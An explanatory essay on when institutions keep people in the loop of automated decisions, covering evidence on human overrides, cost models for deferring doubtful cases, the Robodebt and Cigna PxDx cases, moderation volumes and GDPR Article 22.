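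*Rise of the Machines* reports that, in a randomised experiment in car lending, loans approved by an algorithm earned 10.2% more profit and had 6.8% fewer defaults than loans approved through the usual human process. People did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but worse on riskier and more complex ones. The gap was also wider where underwriters' own interests were more likely to conflict with the lender's.

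This finding complicates the common practice of leaving routine cases to software and sending difficult ones to people. Some cases are difficult because they involve many known facts, which a statistical model may combine better than a person can. Others are difficult because a fact is missing, such as a foreign birth not recorded in the Dutch registers, and an official can help by obtaining that fact.

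At a Chinese small-business lender, loan officers decided alone from 2016 to 2020 and an AI model decided alone from 2021 to mid-2023, according to *The value of Man in AI and Man*, a presentation of research on the firm. The firm then put loan officers back, with the model advising them. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, found that the officers added more to profits when decisions involved more "soft" information (facts that are hard to put in a database, such as an owner's reputation) and less when their interests diverged from the firm's.

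### Making disagreement easier or harder

How an institution presents a system's output can change how often people follow it, even when the information stays the same. Kentucky's bail system created a natural experiment by giving judges an explicit recommendation in some cases and not in others. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright found that a recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Camner McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?* that the risk predictions had not changed. Albright suggests that a recommendation changes how much blame a judge risks. If something goes wrong after a release, the judge can point to the tool's advice only if it favored release.

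Paperwork can also discourage officials from correcting errors if they must give a written reason only when they disagree with the system. Suppose an official has two minutes per file and needs twenty to write a justification. Each disagreement then takes the time allotted to ten other files, so an official who is fairly sure an output is wrong may still approve it.

Avola is a program that applies the rules on welfare eligibility and gives municipal caseworkers recommendations. For a Dutch study, *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) held interviews and workshops about Avola with eight people from the city government, an ombudsman's office and civil society groups. The city stresses in its public register that caseworkers make the final decision. A legal adviser from one of the civil society groups replied that the register couldn't show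 the conditions caseworkers worked under. The adviser worried that they might be short of time and might have to justify each departure from Avola's recommendation in a report that quality-assurance staff would check. The study did not measure whether such a requirement made caseworkers agree with Avola more often.

In its assessment of Avola's effect on fundamental rights, the city was supposed to state how it measured errors. It answered that errors happen but are "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. Without an error rate, the city can't calculate how many mistakes its caseworkers correct or how many they introduce.

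Requiring officials to give reasons for overriding the system may sometimes improve accuracy. The bail study suggests that most judges would have done better with fewer overrides, and having to write a reason might stop an official from acting on a hunch. The requirement reduces both the overrides that correct errors and those that introduce them, so accuracy improves only if the second kind falls more. The risk is that officials who must give reasons only when they disagree with the system can accept a wrong output without any effort. An agency could instead ask for a short reason in a random sample of cases, whether or not the official agreed with the system.

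People often disagree with a system when they can do so without penalty. In the experiment by Sele and Chugunova, participants changed 63% of the recommended estimates, even though the computer had already filled them in and accepting them took no effort. In a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University, described in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question the AI's recommendations instead of accepting them automatically.

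The evidence on explanations is mixed. The 2024 meta-analysis found that showing people the AI's reasons or its level of confidence made no significant difference. The 2026 meta-analysis found that people improved more over working alone when the AI explained its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as an idea to test in further experiments, since the studies with explanations may have differed from the others in other ways.

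Officials' impressions are a poor guide to how much a system constrains them. *Automation and discretion* (de Boer and Raaphorst, 2021) studied 549 inspectors at the Dutch food and product safety authority. Those who worked more with automated systems applied the rules more strictly and felt they had less discretion, but this feeling did not explain the stricter enforcement. They also took more account of colleagues' opinions, which the researchers had not expected from people following a program.

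### Where a reviewer adds most

A reviewer helps most when they have relevant information that the system lacks. The better bail judges used such information, and the Chinese loan officers were most valuable where soft information mattered. The participants in Zurich had no such information and made the predictions slightly worse. Before adding a reviewer, an agency can ask what relevant information that person will have that the software lacks. In a benefit claim, this might be a letter from an employer or a conversation with the applicant. If the official will see only the same fields that the software uses, the agency has little reason to expect many corrections.

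Extra information helps only if reviewers know how to use it, as the judges who gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses show. Reviewers are more likely to learn how if they find out whether their decisions were right. There is less evidence on feedback than on information, and the type of feedback seems to matter. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc describe an earlier experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues in which people predicted whether defendants would reoffend. Telling them that the algorithm was highly accurate did not significantly change how they responded to it. That feedback was about the system, and reviewers also need to know which of their own overrides were mistakes.

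Many reviewers learn of their mistakes only when they have been too lenient. A lender sees which approved customers fail to pay but not which refused customers would have paid. A judge hears about released defendants who commit crimes but not about detained defendants who would have come to court. This can easily make reviewers too strict. An agency can fill part of the gap in feedback by having a sample of cases decided again and showing the original reviewers which of their refusals were wrong.

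Institutions could also divide the task between the person and the software instead of asking the person to second-guess a finished answer. In the 2026 meta-analysis, combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, although this too was only an association. In the decision tasks covered by the 2024 analysis, the person and the AI usually each made a complete decision, and only three of the analysis's 106 experiments had assigned them separate parts in advance. In a benefit office, for example, the official could establish whether a payment was wages or a loan from a relative, and the software could then calculate the award. The official would have no reason to redo the arithmetic, which the software rarely gets wrong.

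## Cost: when an institution will pay for human review

Human review may improve decisions but still cost more than it saves. An institution that considers only money will compare the cost of the review with the losses the review prevents, and will tend to count only the losses it would bear itself.

### What a review has to earn

Let *p* be the chance that a particular output is wrong. A reviewer corrects a wrong output with probability *r* (called *d* above) and spoils a right one with probability *q* (called *f* above). A wrong decision causes a loss *L*, and the institution bears a share *a* of it. Each review costs *c*.

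As before, the gain from a review is the errors corrected minus the errors introduced, or *pr* − (1 − *p*)*q* per case. Review therefore pays the institution when

[*pr* − (1 − *p*)*q*] × *aL* > *c*

In a hypothetical example, software is wrong in 4% of cases, and a reviewer corrects half of the wrong decisions but wrongly changes 1% of the right ones. Each review costs $30, and each wrong decision causes a loss of $5,000. For every hundred cases, the reviewer corrects two wrong decisions and introduces an average of 0.96 new ones. That leaves 1.04 fewer wrong decisions, which reduces losses by $52 per case. An institution that bears the whole loss therefore spends $30 to save $52. If it bears only a fifth of the loss, and the people it decides about bear the rest, it saves only $10.40 per case and has no financial reason to pay for the review.

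The software, the reviewer, and the total benefit of $52 are the same in both cases. The review would pay for itself only if the institution bore at least about 58% of the loss. Legal liability is the main thing that raises the institution's share.

### Sending only the doubtful cases

An institution doesn't have to choose between reviewing everything and reviewing nothing. Solving the condition for *p* gives the error chance above which a single case is worth sending to a person:

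*p* > (*c*/(*aL*) + *q*) / (*r* + *q*)

With the numbers above, the cut-off is 3.1% for the institution that bears the whole loss and 7.8% for the one that bears a fifth of it. If 8,000 of 10,000 cases are easy, with a 1% chance of error, and the other 2,000 are doubtful, with a 16% chance, the average chance of error is still 4%.

| | Net gain, institution bears all of the loss | Net gain, institution bears a fifth |
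|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | $0 | $0 |
| Review all 10,000 cases | $220,000 | −$196,000 |
| Review the 2,000 doubtful cases | $656,000 | $83,200 |

Sorting the cases makes review worthwhile even for the institution that bears little of the loss. It also improves the decisions, because in the easy cases the reviewer introduces about twice as many errors as they correct. When an output has less than about a 2% chance of being wrong, this reviewer would make the decisions worse even if the review were free.

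The idea of a cut-off is much older than present-day AI. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, studied pattern-recognition systems that could decline to classify an input. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* explains that, under Chow's rule, the system abstains when the expected loss from answering is greater than the cost of abstaining. The cut-off above reduces to this rule, *p* > *c*/*L*, if the reviewer never makes a mistake (*r* = 1 and *q* = 0) and the institution bears the whole loss. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) applies the same test to AI answers that may be faulty. If the chance of a fault is 30%, an answer should go to a person when review costs 20% of the loss it would prevent, but not when it costs 40%.

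The assumption that the reviewer is perfect makes a large difference. In the invented example, Chow's rule would send every case with more than a 0.6% chance of error to a person, including all the easy cases that the real reviewer makes worse. The rule also depends on good estimates of *p*. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* showed that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each output class.

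Separate thresholds also make sense when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, studied software that predicts whether the Columbia River will be dangerously warm for salmon. Their illustrative costs are 100 units for a missed warm day, 3 for a false alarm and 1 for a review. If the reviewer is always right, a person should review a "safe" prediction when its chance of being wrong is above 1%, and a "too warm" prediction when that chance is above 33%.

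A benefit agency faces a similar difference, but it also bears unequal shares of the two losses. It bears the full loss from a mistaken payment, while the applicant bears most of the loss from a wrongful refusal. If the two mistakes were equally harmful, an agency that based its decisions on its own budget would check approvals more readily than refusals.

### Teaching software when to ask

Researchers on *learning to defer* try to build software that decides which cases to hand over to a human expert. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) credits Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri (2016) with establishing the training of a predictor and a deferral function together, and Madras and colleagues with first framing the version that takes the expert's decisions into account.

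If both kinds of mistake cost the same and review is free, the best rule is to defer to the person when they are more likely to be right than the software. The review condition leads to the same rule. Suppose a reviewer judges each case afresh and is right with probability *A*, whatever the software concluded. Then *r* = *A* and *q* = 1 − *A*, and the expression in brackets becomes *A* − (1 − *p*), the reviewer's accuracy minus the software's. The reviewer has to be more accurate than the software on the cases they actually receive, which may be much harder or easier than average. For one set of cases in the river study, Yu and colleagues calculated that a reviewer had to be right about 93% of the time to improve accuracy.

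Cases that a person would judge better than the software are hard to identify when the person has information the software lacks. In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) proved that the part of the system that assigns decisions to the person or the software must be accurate enough to identify where each is better. They argue that this accuracy is unattainable when the person relies on information the system can't observe. For example, a benefits official may judge a claim much better than the software because the applicant has sent a letter from an employer, but software that can't read the letter can't identify the claim as one the official would judge better.

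Reviewers are most useful when they have extra information, but an institution can't know what they will find before it pays for the review. An agency can partly avoid this problem by looking for signs that information is missing. The Dutch Social Insurance Bank, for example, sent foreign births to officials because its registers lacked the data.

More elaborate methods don't reliably solve the problem. In the river study, a model that used six kinds of warning signal ranked likely errors slightly better than plain confidence did. But it sent 44% of days to review and cost 0.567 units a day, while Chow's rule sent 31% and cost 0.416. A fully automatic system that took the unequal costs into account came to 0.596 units a day. When Yu and colleagues moved the system to ten other river stations, its check for unfamiliar data flagged every case. Reviewing everything was the cheapest policy at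 eight of the stations, but only if reviewers were perfect and could take unlimited cases. These results come from one task with assumed costs, but they suggest that an agency should try a well-calibrated confidence score before buying anything more complicated. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) also proves that its newer method is equivalent to Chow's rule under certain conditions.

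A high price can also end human review. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) tested a system that either accepts a language model's answer or sends the question to a limited supply of experts. A wrong answer cost at most 2 units. Experts were still worth using in many situations when a review cost 1 unit, but the system stopped using them when it cost 3 units or more.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when an agency finds human review too expensive and the people affected bear most of the loss. The scheme was meant to recover welfare payments from people who had understated their earnings. Before it began, the Department of Human Services compared recipients' declared earnings with tax records, and a compliance officer examined the files with the largest discrepancies, about 20,000 a year according to the law blog barnoldlaw (2023).

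The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) quotes a November 2014 internal email reporting 260,000 matches for one financial year and enough staff to review about 30,000. The usual method required verification from the employer, the recipient or both. The department proposed to keep that method for the highest-risk cases and calculate other debts automatically from tax data, without asking employers. If the department had not automated the work, then, most of the 260,000 matches would have gone uninvestigated.

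A draft brief from January 2015 planned 866,857 interventions and estimated gross savings of A$1.2 billion. At 30,000 reviews a year, officers would have needed almost 29 years to review them all. But the projected saving was nearly A$1,400 per intervention, so even a review costing several hundred dollars would have left a surplus if the debts had been real. The shortage of officers, which was a reason to do without human review, was therefore also a reason to hire more.

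Many of the debts weren't real, because the scheme estimated fortnightly income by dividing a person's annual earnings equally among the year's 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost their job and correctly reported no earnings while on benefits. Averaging made it look as if they had earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when they had no work. The department then asked the recipient to prove otherwise. An officer could have found the mistake by phoning the employer, but the new process had removed that step.

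The department had some warning. An internal analysis of the 866,857 records found that averaging increased debts by 13.06%. In November 2014 a policy adviser at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, wrote that the method was not consistent with the legislation, and the department's lawyers raised doubts the following month. A Cabinet committee approved the proposal in March 2015. The Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme found that the proposal did not disclose the averaging or the legal problem. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Department of Social Services while the proposal was being prepared.

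Recipients bore the losses first. Many paid the claimed debts, while others had the money taken from their tax refunds or faced debt collectors, according to Services Australia's *Notice of proposed settlement* (2025). *Accountability and justice*, which argued for a royal commission, estimated that the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Australia's Robodebt scheme* reports that the Royal Commission heard from the mothers of young men who had died by suicide after the government raised debts against them.

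The government began to bear more of the cost only after it stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019. A court approved the first class action settlement in 2021, which PPESydney, a political economy site, breaks down into A$721 million in refunds, A$112 million in compensation and A$398 million in cancelled debts. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million in compensation, plus A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says payments based on individual assessments should start in mid-2028, more than 13 years after the draft brief.

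The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. Totals like this need care, because refunds return money the government should never have taken, and cancelling false debts only removes income it was never due. Eureka Street's *Robodebt anatomy of a scandal* gives the Royal Commission's figure of A$565.2 million for the cost of a scheme that was supposed to raise A$1.7 billion. On either measure the savings did not appear, as the social policy scholar Whiteford also concludes.

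The average false debt was about A$4,000. Suppose an officer's review cost A$300, caught 90% of false debts and wrongly cancelled 1% of true ones (these three figures are invented). An agency that bore the whole loss should have reviewed any debt with more than about a 9% chance of being false. An agency that expected to bear only 5% of the loss would never have paid for a review, even if it knew every debt was false.

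The incentive was probably worse than this, because the department's forecast counted the debts as savings, so an overstated debt made the scheme look better until somebody successfully challenged it. The model therefore explains why dropping the check was attractive, but not the whole decision, because there is no sign that officials weighed the cost of reviews against the harm from false debts, and Cabinet lacked the information to do so.

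### Michigan's fraud findings

In 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a system that could find that a claimant had committed fraud without an official examining the case. The claimant then had to repay the benefits and a penalty, and the state could take the money from their wages and tax refunds. When the state later re-examined the findings the software had made alone, it reversed most of them. It repaid money to claimants and eventually settled a class action.

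Both schemes could charge people more than the government said it had lost. Australia added a 10% recovery fee to many Robodebt debts. Michigan's fraud penalties were much larger, so a false finding there looked especially profitable until someone overturned it. In both places, claimants had to pay before the government did.

### Which loans still go to an underwriter

Lenders face the same choice with more of their own money at stake, because they bear most of the loss when software approves a loan that the customer can't repay. Review is more worthwhile for larger loans, since checking a large application doesn't cost proportionally more than checking a small one. The next table assumes that a bad loan loses half its value, that a review costs $100, and that the reviewer is the same as in the first example.

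| Loan | Loss if it goes bad | Send to an underwriter if the chance of error is above |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $1,000 | 21.6% |
| $20,000 | $10,000 | 3.9% |
| $200,000 | $100,000 | 2.2% |

These invented figures fit usual practice, in which software decides many applications for credit cards and small personal loans while people still decide on large business loans. A larger loan can also justify a longer review. If the underwriter spent $1,000 on the $200,000 loan, the cut-off would rise to 3.9%, but the extra time might help them catch more mistakes. For very large loans, the cost of a review hardly matters, and the main reason to skip it is that the underwriter might replace a good decision with a worse one.

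A loan's complexity is a weaker reason to involve a person than its size. In the car-lending experiment described earlier, underwriters matched the algorithm on simple loans and did worse on complex ones. A complicated application raises *p*, the chance that the software is wrong, but it may lower *r* by even more. Complexity favours people when it involves soft information, as it did at the Chinese small-business lender. A lender deciding which loans to send to underwriters should therefore consider how much is at stake and whether the underwriter can learn something new.

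Lenders have less reason to check refusals than approvals. If software wrongly refuses a $20,000 car loan, the lender loses perhaps a few hundred dollars in profit, but the applicant may lose a job that they can't reach without a car. Even a private firm that pays for its own bad loans can spend too little on reviewing decisions that hurt other people.

### What the calculation leaves out

Institutions often don't know *p*. The Dutch city that used Avola, for instance, could give no error rate for it. Reviewing fewer cases makes *p* harder to estimate, because reviews are one of the main ways to discover errors. An agency that stops checking because mistakes seem rare may therefore not notice an increase. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, making expert review more expensive also reduced the feedback the system used to learn when to request it.

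The condition also treats every case separately, although software can repeat the same mistake thousands of times. A random sample can therefore be worth reviewing even when each review is expected to cost more than it saves on its own case. Suppose a faulty update adds 200 wrong decisions to a batch of 10,000, at a loss of $5,000 each. Reviewing 500 random cases at $30 each would cost $15,000 and include about ten of the new errors. The reviewer from the first example would catch about five, perhaps enough to reveal the fault. Finding it early could save up to $1 million, or $200,000 for an institution that bears a fifth of the loss.

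Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, include this kind of spread in a model of AI agents. If errors don't spread and the expected harm from an unreviewed action is 80% of the cost of a review, reviewing nothing is cheapest. At the rate of spread they assume, reviewing about 92% of actions is cheapest. They acknowledge that nobody has estimated the model's parameters, so the result shows only how much the assumption about spread can matter.

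The values of *r* and *q* are not fixed either. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models reviewers whose accuracy rises as they learn a task and falls as they tire. An agency that lowers its cut-off sends its staff more cases, and the extra reviews may be worth less than calculated if the staff become exhausted.

Some losses have no agreed price. An economist can estimate what a family pays in interest after losing a benefit, but there is no comparable figure for months of fear about a false debt, or for a suicide. Leaving these harms out sets their value at zero, while putting a very high price on them would justify reviewing almost any decision that might cause them. Choosing *L* is therefore partly a moral and political judgement, as is choosing whose costs to count. The second choice can be written into law, as in Colorado, which limits human review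 to what is "commercially reasonable".

Budgets also make the cost of review easier to see than the cost of errors. A reviewer's salary is a known expense this year, and a manager who cuts it can report the saving immediately. The errors that follow are uncertain, and another department may have to pay the legal bill years later. In November 2014, a Robodebt official expected savings of nearly A$1 billion over four years. The A$475 million settlement came more than seven years after that period would have ended.

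## Speed: how volume and deadlines remove people

An institution that can afford human review may still lack the time for it. A bank must approve or decline a card payment while the customer waits at the till. A social network receives more posts than any affordable staff could read. A benefit office with a backlog leaves people without money until an official reaches their claim. The scope for human review differs greatly among these cases.

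### Card payments, online posts and benefit queues

Card fraud is the clearest case for letting software decide. The bank has perhaps a second or two to approve a payment. Hiring more reviewers would let it check more payments per hour, but no reviewer can read a customer's history that quickly. Instead, analysts set the rules in advance, and staff later deal with customers whose cards the software has blocked. Banks can also text customers to ask whether they made the payment, which works well because customers know the answer and the software doesn't. Most wrongly declined payments are easy to repeat, although a traveller whose only card stops working may be in real trouble.

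Online posts rarely have such a tight deadline. A moderator could judge many of them in a minute or two, but there are far too many for moderators to review them all. In *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, Clyde (2021) describes how social networks use software to pick out posts that look suspicious. The software removes some at once and passes others to a moderator, who works through a list of check boxes under pressure to go faster.

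An office with a backlog may have nearly enough staff. Suppose it receives 10,000 claims a month and decides 9,500. After a year, 6,000 people are waiting, and a new claimant waits about 19 days before an official opens the file. If software decided only the simplest fifth of new claims, officials would receive 8,000 a month and, working at the same pace, could clear the backlog in four months.

### Four seconds per case

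A high volume of cases can make human review meaningless even if no one abolishes it. Suppose an agency must have a person review each of a million cases a month. At five minutes per case, the work takes about 83,300 hours a month, which requires about 694 reviewers working 120 hours each. The table shows what happens if the agency hires fewer.

| Reviewers | Time per case if they review everything | Share of cases they could review for five minutes |
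|---|---|---|
| 694 | 5 minutes | 100% |
| 100 | 43 seconds | 14.4% |
| 10 | 4.3 seconds | 1.4% |

The ten reviewers cannot open a file in 4.3 seconds, so a manager who has to keep up will probably let them approve cases in batches and will judge them by how many they clear. The review that the rule requires then exists in name only. Growth can have the same effect. If the agency with 694 reviewers took on four times as many cases without hiring, each case would get 75 seconds.

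Clyde argues that human review can never keep pace with software, and that a company with enough staff to review every decision properly would not need the software. This is a good objection to reviewing everything, but ten reviewers could still spend five minutes on each of 14,400 cases. If the software could identify the 20,000 most doubtful cases, 14 reviewers could read them all, but they would never see the mistakes the software made with high confidence.

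### Cigna's claims system

The best-documented example of very fast review comes from Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. Its PxDx system (short for "procedure to diagnosis") checks the patient's condition against a list of those for which Cigna accepts the billed test or treatment. If the condition is on the list, Cigna pays. Otherwise, the system marks the claim for denial and sends it to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna.

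ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, investigated the system with The Capitol Forum in 2023. According to internal documents they obtained, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes per claim, the work would have taken 25,000 hours and required 104 doctors working at the rate in the example above. One medical director denied about 121,000 claims in the two months, which would have taken one person seven years at five minutes each.

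Doctors may have spent even less than 1.2 seconds on each claim. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that it took ten seconds to submit 50 denials at a time, and former employees said the doctors signed off on batches without seeing patients' records. Cigna also sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". In a reply that July, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as a way to speed up payments to doctors for a small number of relatively low-cost procedures. Cigna says it automatically pays 94% of the claims that go through PxDx, that PxDx denials are less than 1% of all its claims, and that the system only matches codes and uses no AI. It also says that the review happens after treatment, so it doesn't stop anyone from getting care, and that most patients pay nothing extra after a denial.

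Both accounts may be largely right. If the 300,000 denials were the remaining 6%, PxDx handled about 5 million claims in those two months and paid 4.7 million quickly. But Cigna could have paid those claims just as quickly and held the rest until a doctor had read them. Waiting would not have delayed any patient's treatment, and the doctors who had sent the bills were going to be refused payment anyway.

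Cost explains the fast denials better than speed does. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial, in which a nurse and then a medical director reviewed the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. Cigna had therefore simply paid many small claims. In 2014, it considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list and estimated that this would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save about $2.4 million. That is about $135 per denial, so a full review of each claim would probably have cost more than it saved. Alan Muney, the doctor who led the design of PxDx, said that reviewing every denial by hand would mean hiring many more medical directors. In cases like the nerve test, PxDx let Cigna deny claims it would otherwise have paid without review, so it didn't take a decision away from doctors.

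Hilton (2025), in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, quotes Cigna's argument that Medicare's administrators have long used similar processes. But ProPublica reports that the system in Medicare and Medicaid stops wrongly coded claims and doesn't refuse payment on medical grounds. This difference matters because software can spot a missing code without a doctor's help, while deciding whether a patient needed a test often takes judgement.

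One of the denied claims was for a $350 vitamin D test. The patient, a physician, appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the patient's records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found it justified, and Cigna paid. The second doctor had apparently looked at the records and still reached the wrong answer, so more time would not have prevented every mistake.

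### The lawsuits over PxDx

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Their health plans said that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that its doctors did decide, using the PxDx algorithm. The judge rejected this argument in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025). He wrote that the wording of the plan rules out leaving the decision to an algorithm while a doctor merely "pushes the button", and that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request could not even oversee the algorithm.

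At that stage the judge had to assume that the patients' allegations were true, so his order doesn't establish the 1.2 seconds as a fact. He also found that the claims of three of the six plaintiffs had never gone through PxDx. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied the 1.2-second allegation and denied that PxDx is an "algorithm", but admitted using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary.

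One of the three remaining plaintiffs left the case on 12 August 2026, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). Later that month the two sides were still gathering evidence, and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. Their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposed 29 October as the date for the patients to ask the court to let them represent a wider class. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

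ProPublica reported in May 2023 that a House committee had asked Cigna for documents. The committee noted that about 80% of appealed denials in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans were overturned. Those denials concerned requests for approval before treatment, so the figure doesn't measure PxDx's error rate.

### Who removes a post

Records required by the EU's Digital Services Act help show how platforms divide this work between people and software. When a platform removes or restricts a post, it must send a statement of its reasons to a public database. In the statement, the platform reports whether software detected the post and whether the decision was fully, partly or not automated.

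These records are easy to misread. Platforms classify their own decisions, so two companies with the same process may report it differently. A moderator might have spent two minutes or two seconds on a removal labelled "partly automated". A platform that deletes millions of spam comments will look more automated than one that mostly handles complaints about harassment, even if both treat harassment the same way. The database also covers only posts that a platform acted against, so it can't be used to count the harmful posts that the software missed.

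Platforms can respond to volume by changing their staff or by changing how much they try to police. TikTok announced cuts to moderation jobs in Berlin and London in 2025 as it moved more of the work to software. Meta said in January 2025 that its systems had been making too many mistakes, and that it would stop using software to search for less serious violations and wait for users to report them instead. A narrower search leaves up more posts that break the rules, but it gives moderators fewer cases and more time for each. Platforms therefore partly choose the volume that makes human review look impossible.

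### What a delay costs the applicant

Slow decisions also do harm, even when they are careful, because a family waiting for benefits may be unable to pay its rent. Suppose that reviewing 10,000 benefit claims by hand adds 30 days to each and prevents 100 wrongful refusals, each of which would have taken seven months to correct. The reviews add 300,000 days of waiting and save about 21,000, so applicants as a group would wait less without them.

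But counting days is an incomplete measure of harm. A month's delay spread over many families may do less damage than seven months without money for one of them, and many people who are wrongly refused never appeal, so they lose the money permanently. The result also depends on everyone waiting for the review. If the office paid clear approvals at once and had officials read only the proposed refusals, most families would get their money sooner and the officials could still prevent the 100 mistakes. A fast refusal lets the applicant appeal or look for help elsewhere sooner, but it helps much less than a fast payment.

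An agency that claims to have cut waiting times should publish its error rates from before and after the change, with approvals and refusals counted separately. It should also count the time people spend getting mistakes corrected as part of the wait. Otherwise it can report a one-day wait for a claimant it wrongly refused after a day and paid months later.

### Sampling, holds and speed limits

An institution that can't review every case in time can check a sample. A random sample of 1,000 cases takes about 83 hours at five minutes each, less than a month's work for one reviewer. If 20 were decided wrongly, the error rate for all the cases is probably between about 1% and 3%, whether there are a hundred thousand cases or a million. But if only 1% of decisions are refusals, the sample will contain about ten of them, which is too few to learn much about refusals, so the institution needs a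 separate sample of those.

Small daily samples help catch sudden faults. Reading 50 cases a day takes a little over four hours. If the software is normally wrong 1% of the time, a reviewer will find a mistake about every other day. If an update pushes the rate to 10%, the reviewer will find about five a day and should notice the change quickly. Most of the people already affected won't be in the sample, so the agency also has to reopen their cases.

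A temporary hold gives a person time to review a case before a decision does lasting harm. A bank can pause a large transfer while it calls the customer, and a platform can stop recommending a post until a moderator has seen it. An agency that suspects a claimant of hiding income can keep paying benefits until an official has examined the evidence. What the institution does during the hold determines who bears the loss from the delay. The agency risks losing some money if it keeps paying, but if it stops, the claimant may miss a rent payment before anyone has decided the case.

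Holds also need staff to review them. If software pauses 500 payments a day and reviewers clear 400, the queue grows by 100 a day, and after a few months a pause is hard to distinguish from a refusal. The institution can set a time limit, after which the payment goes through unless a person has found a reason to stop it. That works for benefits but is risky for suspected fraud, because a thief can wait for the limit to pass.

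The last option is to limit how many decisions the software may make in a day. The ten reviewers in the earlier example can read 14,400 cases a month properly, or about 480 a day, so their agency could cap the software at 480 proposed refusals a day. If it found more, managers would see a queue and have to choose openly between hiring staff and dropping the weaker cases. A limit also contains mistakes, since a fault that took three days to discover could affect at most 1,440 people.

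Before Robodebt, checks by Australia's compliance officers acted as a limit of this kind, which the department lost when it removed the checks. A cap would have been a simple safeguard there. It would work poorly for card fraud, because criminals can try thousands of stolen cards in an hour, and a bank that stopped blocking cards once it reached a daily maximum would pay for the fraud on the rest.

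## Which decisions the law reserves for people

Cost and speed usually favor removing people from automated decisions, and the law is the main reason they stay. Legislators have used two tests to determine which decisions require a person. The first restricts fully automated decisions when they seriously affect the person concerned. The second allows them only where the statute would have left an official no discretion.

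The two tests restrict different decisions.

| Decision | Restricted because the effect is serious | Restricted because the law leaves discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Awarding child benefit in a standard case | Yes | No |
| Stopping a job-seeker's payment when the law says the agency "may" | Yes | Yes |
| Charging a small late fee fixed by statute | No | No |
| Waiving that fee "where fair" | No | Yes |

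### Article 22 and its exceptions

Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts solely automated decisions with serious effects, uses the first test. In the SCHUFA case, the EU's highest court read it as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it, even though it is worded as a right.

The prohibition has three exceptions. An organisation may automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automation must include suitable safeguards, but Article 22 doesn't list them. An organisation can use sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, in these decisions only with explicit consent or under a law that serves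 a substantial public interest.

Public agencies rely mainly on the second exception. Dutch law, for example, permits solely automated decisions that an agency needs for a legal duty or a public task, as long as they don't involve profiling (using personal data to evaluate or predict something about someone). A standard child benefit award fits this description. Article 22 therefore lets national parliaments decide how much of the benefit system to leave to human decision-makers. It reserves few decisions for people outright, and often only shifts human involvement from before the decision to after it.

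### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a new version of Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital rules. It would allow a solely automated decision only where one of the same three conditions applies. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, described this as a move away from a general ban, and EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, said that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. The new structure matters less than these criticisms suggest, because the article would still forbid any solely automated decision that meets none of the three conditions.

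The proposed change to the contract exception matters more. At present, if a person could make the decision just as effectively, that counts against a company's claim that automation is necessary. Under the proposal, that would no longer be enough to defeat the claim. A lender with 200 applications a week could have its staff read them but still argue that its contracts made automation necessary.

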